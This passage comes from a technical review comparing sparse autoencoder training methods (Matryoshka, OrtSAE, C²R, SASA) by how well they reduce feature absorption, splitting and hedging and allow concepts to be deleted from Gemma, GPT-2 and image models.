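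The unlabelled Matryoshka SAE in the same smaller experiment is a useful control. It averaged 89.3, achieving nearly half of SAEParate's gain, so some improvement is possible without labels. But the researchers didn't measure splitting or absorption in that SAE, so it isn't clear whether reducing either caused the improvement.

Another control is to remove concepts that had no labels during training. Both papers did this for styles, training on half of them and testing on the rest. On the unseen styles, SAEmnesia averaged 73.8 and SAEParate averaged 79.8, compared with 72.3 for SAeUron. Labels for the target style can't explain SAEParate's gain, so its training probably improved the SAE more generally, although the extra encoder layer may have contributed. Neither paper ran this test on the benchmark's objects, where SAeUron had more trouble.

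Neither paper varied the amount of splitting while keeping the labels the same. Researchers could do this by training two SAEs with the same labels, assigning each object to one latent in the first and four in the second, and suppressing all the assigned latents. If the first SAE deleted objects more cleanly, splitting would be the likely cause of the difference. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from the labels or from knowing which latents to suppress.

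## Training comparisons: whether Matryoshka and other variants help

Several newer training methods for language-model SAEs use no labels, unlike the image experiments, which needed labels for the concepts to be removed. These methods change the loss or the architecture so that training no longer favors absorption or overlap between latents. If absorption is why deletion fails, SAEs trained this way should allow concepts to be deleted more cleanly.

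### The Matryoshka loss

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of cut-off points. For every cut-off $m$, the first $m$ latents must rebuild the activation without help from the rest:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \le m} f_i\,d_i \Big\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

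The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ revives latents that have stopped firing. Sparsity comes from the BatchTopK rule.

The toy model with a parent direction $p$ and a child direction $c$ shows what the extra terms do. Suppose the parent latent comes first and the child latent second, with one cut-off after each. On a child input, $x = p + c$, the squared errors are:

| Solution | Error with the parent latent alone | Error with both latents | Latents active |
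|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Absorbing | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss counts reconstruction error only with both the parent and child latents available, so absorption saves an active latent without raising the error. In the Matryoshka loss, if the parent latent doesn't fire on "short", the first level's reconstruction has no S direction at all, because the latent for "short" isn't available there. Absorption then lowers the total loss only if the saved latent can reduce the error elsewhere by more than the missing direction adds. If there are five levels and the child latent is in the last, the missing direction raises the error at all four smaller levels.

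This protection works only between levels. If parent and child latents sit in the same level, every cut-off includes both or neither, and training favors absorption as much as before. Results from Bussmann and colleagues fit this reasoning. Absorption increased with three levels instead of five and decreased slightly with ten, though the ten-level SAE preserved the model's predictions much less well.

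### From toy data to Gemma

Bussmann and colleagues first trained ordinary and Matryoshka SAEs on artificial 20-dimensional activations in which child features appeared only with their parents. In the ordinary SAE, parent latents stopped firing whenever a child was present, while in the Matryoshka SAE they kept firing and the decoder directions closely matched the true features. However, the researchers list an automatic sparsity adjustment only for the Matryoshka SAE, which moves it towards the true average of 1.23 features per input. This weakens the comparison, because a looser limit on active latents can reduce absorption by itself.

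In the TinyStories model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". Unlike the ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, it also kept a general latent for female words that still fired on both names.

The main comparison, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, matched the two SAEs for sparsity, with an L0 of 40. Both had 65,536 latents and were trained on the same data in the same order. The Matryoshka SAE had five levels, the smallest with 2,048 latents.

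| Measure at L0 = 40 | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| First-letter absorption | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The toy calculation predicts the small loss in reconstruction, since a parent latent that fires together with its child uses part of the budget of 40 active latents. At higher L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstructions.

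The Matryoshka loss also seems to reduce composition. When Bussmann and colleagues trained small SAEs on the decoder directions of larger ones, the small SAEs explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions but only 42% in Matryoshka directions. Matryoshka latents therefore share fewer parts, which is useful for deletion. But because absorption, splitting and composition all fell together, the method is a poor test of absorption alone.

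The advantage on first letters did not carry over to GPT-2 Small, so the Matryoshka loss evidently does not guarantee a tenfold reduction in absorption. In the comparison by Dalili and Mahdavi, the Matryoshka SAE did no better than BatchTopK on full absorption of first letters. On word families it had the lowest average score of the designs with single directions, but the margin was small (46.4% against 55.2% for BatchTopK). The higher L0 of 120, the smaller model or the choice of levels could explain the difference from Gemma.

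Google DeepMind has since used a Matryoshka loss to train Gemma Scope 2, its SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models, so the absorption rates from the original Gemma Scope may not apply to the new SAEs.

### Deletion scores

Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics in SAEBench at L0 values from 40 to 200. Three of the five involve removing or changing a concept: the ablation tests SCR and TPP, and the attribute-swapping test RAVEL. The other two are absorption and sparse probing. Matryoshka SAEs beat other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR and absorption.

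Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead over ordinary SAEs above an L0 of 200. One likely reason is that ordinary SAEs show less absorption when more latents can fire, so nesting has less absorption to reduce. Someone who can accept a dense SAE may therefore gain little from the Matryoshka loss.

Unlearning, the test closest to what a developer would want, is not among the five. Part of the reason may be that SAEBench, when choosing latents to clamp, discards any that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text, or 0.1% in the stricter setting. In one Matryoshka SAE that Bussmann and colleagues examined, the first 2,304 latents supplied about 22 of the 32 active latents per token, so each fired on about 1% of tokens on average. The selection rule could therefore discard many of the general latents that nesting was meant to keep intact. This is a guess from averages, and a general biology latent might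 fire rarely enough on Wikipedia text to be kept.

The unlearning test also distinguishes less well between autoencoder designs, because it relies on negative clamping and because Gemma-2-2B contained enough of the relevant knowledge for only one of the available question sets.

### Hedging in the narrow levels

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, which can mix features that occur together into one latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on data with two features. The latent learned one feature correctly when the two appeared independently, but when the second appeared only with the first, the latent learned a mixture with about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

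A short calculation gives nearly the same mixture. Suppose the parent appears on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always with the parent, as in the experiment. Ignoring biases and the sparsity penalty, the best single direction for reconstruction is the leading eigenvector of

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.25 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

whose entries are the average products of the two features' strengths. That eigenvector has 0.24 of the child for every 1 of the parent. Rebuilding a little of both features gives a smaller squared error than rebuilding one perfectly and ignoring the other.

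This mixed latent harms deletion differently from absorption. Zeroing it reduces the parent on every input, as it should, but also damages the child. On parent-only inputs, the parent almost disappears, falling to 0.05, but the child is pushed from 0 to −0.22. On child inputs, the child falls from 1 to 0.72 and the parent overshoots zero, reaching −0.17.

Hedging can occur between features that are correlated but not hierarchical. When the second feature could also appear alone, but less often, the latent mixed it in under a weak sparsity penalty and stopped under a penalty 100 times stronger. When the two features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second, and a stronger penalty made no difference. Zeroing such a latent would strengthen the second feature.

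To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and kept training it, along with a copy that had no added latents. If an old latent had contained part of a concept that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement along 64 random directions. Absorption shouldn't affect this measure, because it changes the parent latent's encoder but not its decoder direction.

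SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer showed far more hedging than wider ones, but hedging did not reach zero even at 65,536 latents. In one case, the added latent responded to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the added latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets.

Narrowing an SAE to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging. A Matryoshka SAE has the same tradeoff within one dictionary. Its smallest level in the Gemma comparison had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was severe.

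Absorption subtracts the child direction from the parent's encoder and hedging adds it, so the two effects might cancel. To test this, Chanin and colleagues gave each level's loss a weight $\beta_m$. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect SAE. Removing the inner loss led to absorption, and letting it dominate led to hedging.

Chanin and colleagues then trained five-level SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, making each level's weight a fixed multiple of the next larger level's and training ten SAEs for each multiple. A multiple of about 0.75, which gives the smallest level a weight of 0.32, did better than equal weights on TPP, splitting and sparse probing, and absorption stayed low. SCR instead kept improving as the smaller levels gained weight. Bussmann and colleagues also saw SCR get worse when they weighted the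 levels by the number of latents each added. Chanin and colleagues don't fully understand why SCR and TPP disagree here. Chanin's later audit suggests that the disagreement may come from the tests themselves, since how well they track an SAE's true quality depends on how many latents they zero.

No single weight per level can suit every family of concepts. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent.

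### Known features and soft absorption

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on artificial data like that in Chanin's audit of SCR and TPP. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best of the five designs, though they reconstructed the data poorly. Their latents averaged an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting their corresponding features.

Ordinary linear probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an F1 of 0.974. If precision and recall were equal, a latent with an F1 of 0.88 would miss about one in eight appearances of its feature, and zeroing the latent would not remove the feature in those cases. The probes would miss about one in 40.

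Every feature in this data is a single direction, so curved or otherwise non-linear features can't explain the gap. The gap is therefore good evidence that the training method is still at fault. Some of it probably comes from hedging, since the SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose that ratio because they think SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well.

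They also tested an SAE that chooses its latents one after another, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. It had the best reconstruction of the five but recovered the features poorly. As they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved while its latents got worse. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has become more suitable for removing concepts.

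In soft absorption, a parent latent fires on all the right inputs, but too weakly. Grandien and colleagues found that, in SAEs trained on image encodings, nesting reduces soft absorption less than hard absorption, in which the parent fails to fire on some inputs. One possible reason is that the loss uses squared error. If the parent latent fires at 0 instead of 1, the inner level's error rises by 1, but if it fires at 0.9, the error rises by only 0.01. The Matryoshka loss therefore penalizes a slightly weak parent much less than a missing one.

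Grandien and colleagues compared two kinds of nesting. The first, used by Bussmann and colleagues, nests sets of latents. It produced mostly general latents and only 99 clear families, compared with 225 in an ordinary TopK SAE. The second uses the whole dictionary at every level but allows more latents to be active at each successive level. It produced 1,372 families, some several levels deep, in which specific latents fired more consistently with their parents. Another design, which builds the hierarchy into the architecture, made parents and children fire together reliably, but its child latents were often more general than their parents. An SAE can therefore be forced to fire in the right pattern without learning the right concepts. Nobody has yet run the deletion tests on these image SAEs.

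### Penalising latents that overlap

Other methods leave the dictionary flat and penalise signs of absorption directly. In the toy model, an absorbing child latent has the direction $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the parent's direction, compared with 0 for a clean pair. OrtSAE penalises high similarity between decoder directions, so it penalises the absorbing pair more.

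Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, add information about when the latents fire. They argue that ordinary sparsity terms consider each input separately and so cannot penalise an SAE for assigning the same concept to different latents on different inputs. Their penalty instead measures each latent over a whole batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C²R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert_2 + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert_2\big)$$

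Here $n$ is the number of latents, and $Z_i$ lists latent $i$'s activations on every input in the batch. Latent $j(i)$ has the decoder direction most similar to latent $i$'s, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or 0 if that is negative.

In an example batch, the parent appears on 100 inputs and the child on 20 of those. The last column of the table gives the weight multiplied by the sum of norms.

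| Amount of absorption | Total L1 | Sum of batch norms | Weight $\rho^2$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 14.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One third | 114 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Complete | 108 | 15.3 | 0.5 | 7.6 |

The L1 penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, which is the original problem. The sum of batch norms is highest for complete absorption, but it would still favour absorbing a third of the parent. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee depends on a condition of this kind, and found that it held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorbing pairs in trained SAEs. In this example, the weight removes the preference for partial absorption because the clean pair incurs no penalty. However, if the model's own parent and child directions overlap, the penalty will also apply to a correct pair of latents.

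Without the restriction to nearest neighbours, or without the similarity weight, absorption fell sharply, but reconstruction got much worse and composition increased.

Jin and colleagues compared the methods on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, an L0 of 100 and five training runs each. The similarity column shows the average similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, which is a rough sign of composition. The last column measures how well the reconstructions preserve the model's output, where 1 is perfect.

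| Method | Absorption | Latents per letter | Similarity | Output preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | 0.963 |

C²R cuts absorption to about a third of the BatchTopK level without harming reconstruction. The Matryoshka SAE cuts it further, with what looks like a small loss in reconstruction quality here. The difference in absorption between C²R and OrtSAE is within the variation between runs. Splitting could not fall much, because at this L0 even BatchTopK needed barely more than one latent per letter, compared with three at an L0 of 40.

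### Groups of directions

Dalili and Mahdavi change the unit itself, so that a concept with several dimensions, such as the months, need not split. Their subspace-aware SAE, SASA, replaces single latents with groups. Each group $k$ has several encoder directions, stacked in a matrix $E_k$, and as many decoder directions, stacked in $D_k$. On each token, SASA keeps the groups with the strongest overall response and sets the rest to zero. The loss is

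$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \lVert D_k E_k \rVert_*$$

where the nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ adds up the singular values of a matrix. This discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

SASA limits the number of active groups but not the number of directions used inside each one. When parent and child features share a group, absorption doesn't reduce the number of active groups, because the same group is active either way. The incentive to absorb remains when they are in different groups.

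In GPT-2 Small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active per token. This matches the size and sparsity of an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120.

| Measure | SASA | Best design with single directions |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Average absorption, word families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
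| Prediction loss recovered | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The third row shows how often a classifier could identify, for example, the weekday mentioned in a text, using only one group or up to six latents chosen to detect weekdays. In the last row, 100% means that the model predicts text as well as it does with its original activations. SASA therefore leaves about four times as much of the loss unrecovered.

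The result for word families partly reflects the choice of unit. A group of six directions counts as one unit, so it can hold more of a concept than a single latent even if training hasn't arranged the directions any better. With groups of two, average absorption on word families rose to 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE. The first-letter result is more convincing because Dalili and Mahdavi scored each direction separately. Average absorption on letters was 11.3% with groups of six and 13.9% with groups of two, compared with 25.3% for BatchTopK.

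They also tried removing concepts from Mistral 7B. For prompts whose natural next word was a month, they took the group that best detected months and subtracted the part of the activation that lay in the span of the group's decoder directions. The probability of a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. The same edit with a weekday group lowered the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Removing control subspaces lowered each probability by less than two percentage points.

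The edit is therefore specific, but nearly half of the original probability remained. It doesn't depend on the group firing, so the group's failure to fire can't be the reason. More likely, other groups carry part of the concept, or the model also stores it at other tokens or layers. In a related analysis, the two dominant groups for months accounted for 67% of the activation among eight groups selected for month names. The controls were other groups and random directions, not the latents of an ordinary SAE, so the experiment doesn't show that lower absorption made removal easier.

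Larger units may also isolate a concept less well. One group in GPT-2 Small responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupy separate regions within it. Removing the whole group to delete the months would also remove the other three.

### Less absorption without less entanglement

C²R reduced both absorption and splitting, but its RAVEL score stayed about level with the BatchTopK baseline. The score should have improved if absorption were the main cause of entangled attributes. On SCR and TPP, C²R did better than BatchTopK and OrtSAE and roughly matched the Matryoshka SAE.

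| Change in training | First-letter absorption | SCR | TPP | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka loss | Lower | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| C²R penalty | Lower | Higher | Higher | Same |
| More active latents | Lower | Best at moderate L0 | Higher | Higher |

C²R reduced absorption about four fifths as much as the Matryoshka SAE did. If lower absorption explained the Matryoshka SAE's higher RAVEL score, C²R should have shown much of the same gain. Composition, at least as measured by decoder similarity, doesn't explain the difference either, since C²R lowered that similarity more than the Matryoshka loss did. The comparison isn't exact, because the RAVEL gain for Matryoshka SAEs comes from a different study that used different training text.

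C²R may help on some tests and not others because the tests select latents differently. SCR and TPP zero a fixed number of latents, so an SAE scores better when each concept takes up fewer of them. RAVEL trains a mask that can select any number of latents, so spreading a concept over ten does little harm, provided none of the ten also carries another attribute. C²R may mostly have gathered each concept into fewer latents, while leaving country and continent as mixed within single latents as before.

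Defenders of the absorption account could reasonably argue that absorption of continents continued while absorption of first letters declined. Jin and colleagues measured absorption for first letters, whereas RAVEL tests cities and Nobel laureates. C²R also compares each latent only with its nearest neighbour, which for a "France" latent is probably another country and not "Europe". But the nearest neighbour of a "short" latent is probably also another word and not the latent for words starting with "s", and absorption of first letters still fell.

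Jin and colleagues have already trained a series of SAEs that would allow a better test, with penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. As the weight increased, absorption and composition fell steadily, and reconstruction stayed good until the weight passed 5. Measuring continent absorption and RAVEL scores across that series would show whether the two change together.

A variant of the Matryoshka SAE also shows that absorption can improve without deletion improving. Normally the loss at the outer levels also adjusts the inner latents. When Bussmann and colleagues blocked this, absorption improved at low L0 but SCR got worse. Hedging may explain the worse SCR, because the inner levels then train as narrow SAEs with no correction from the latents added later. Chanin and colleagues found clear hedging when they did the same in a toy model. However, this explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding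 that SCR rises as the inner levels gain weight, which should also increase hedging.
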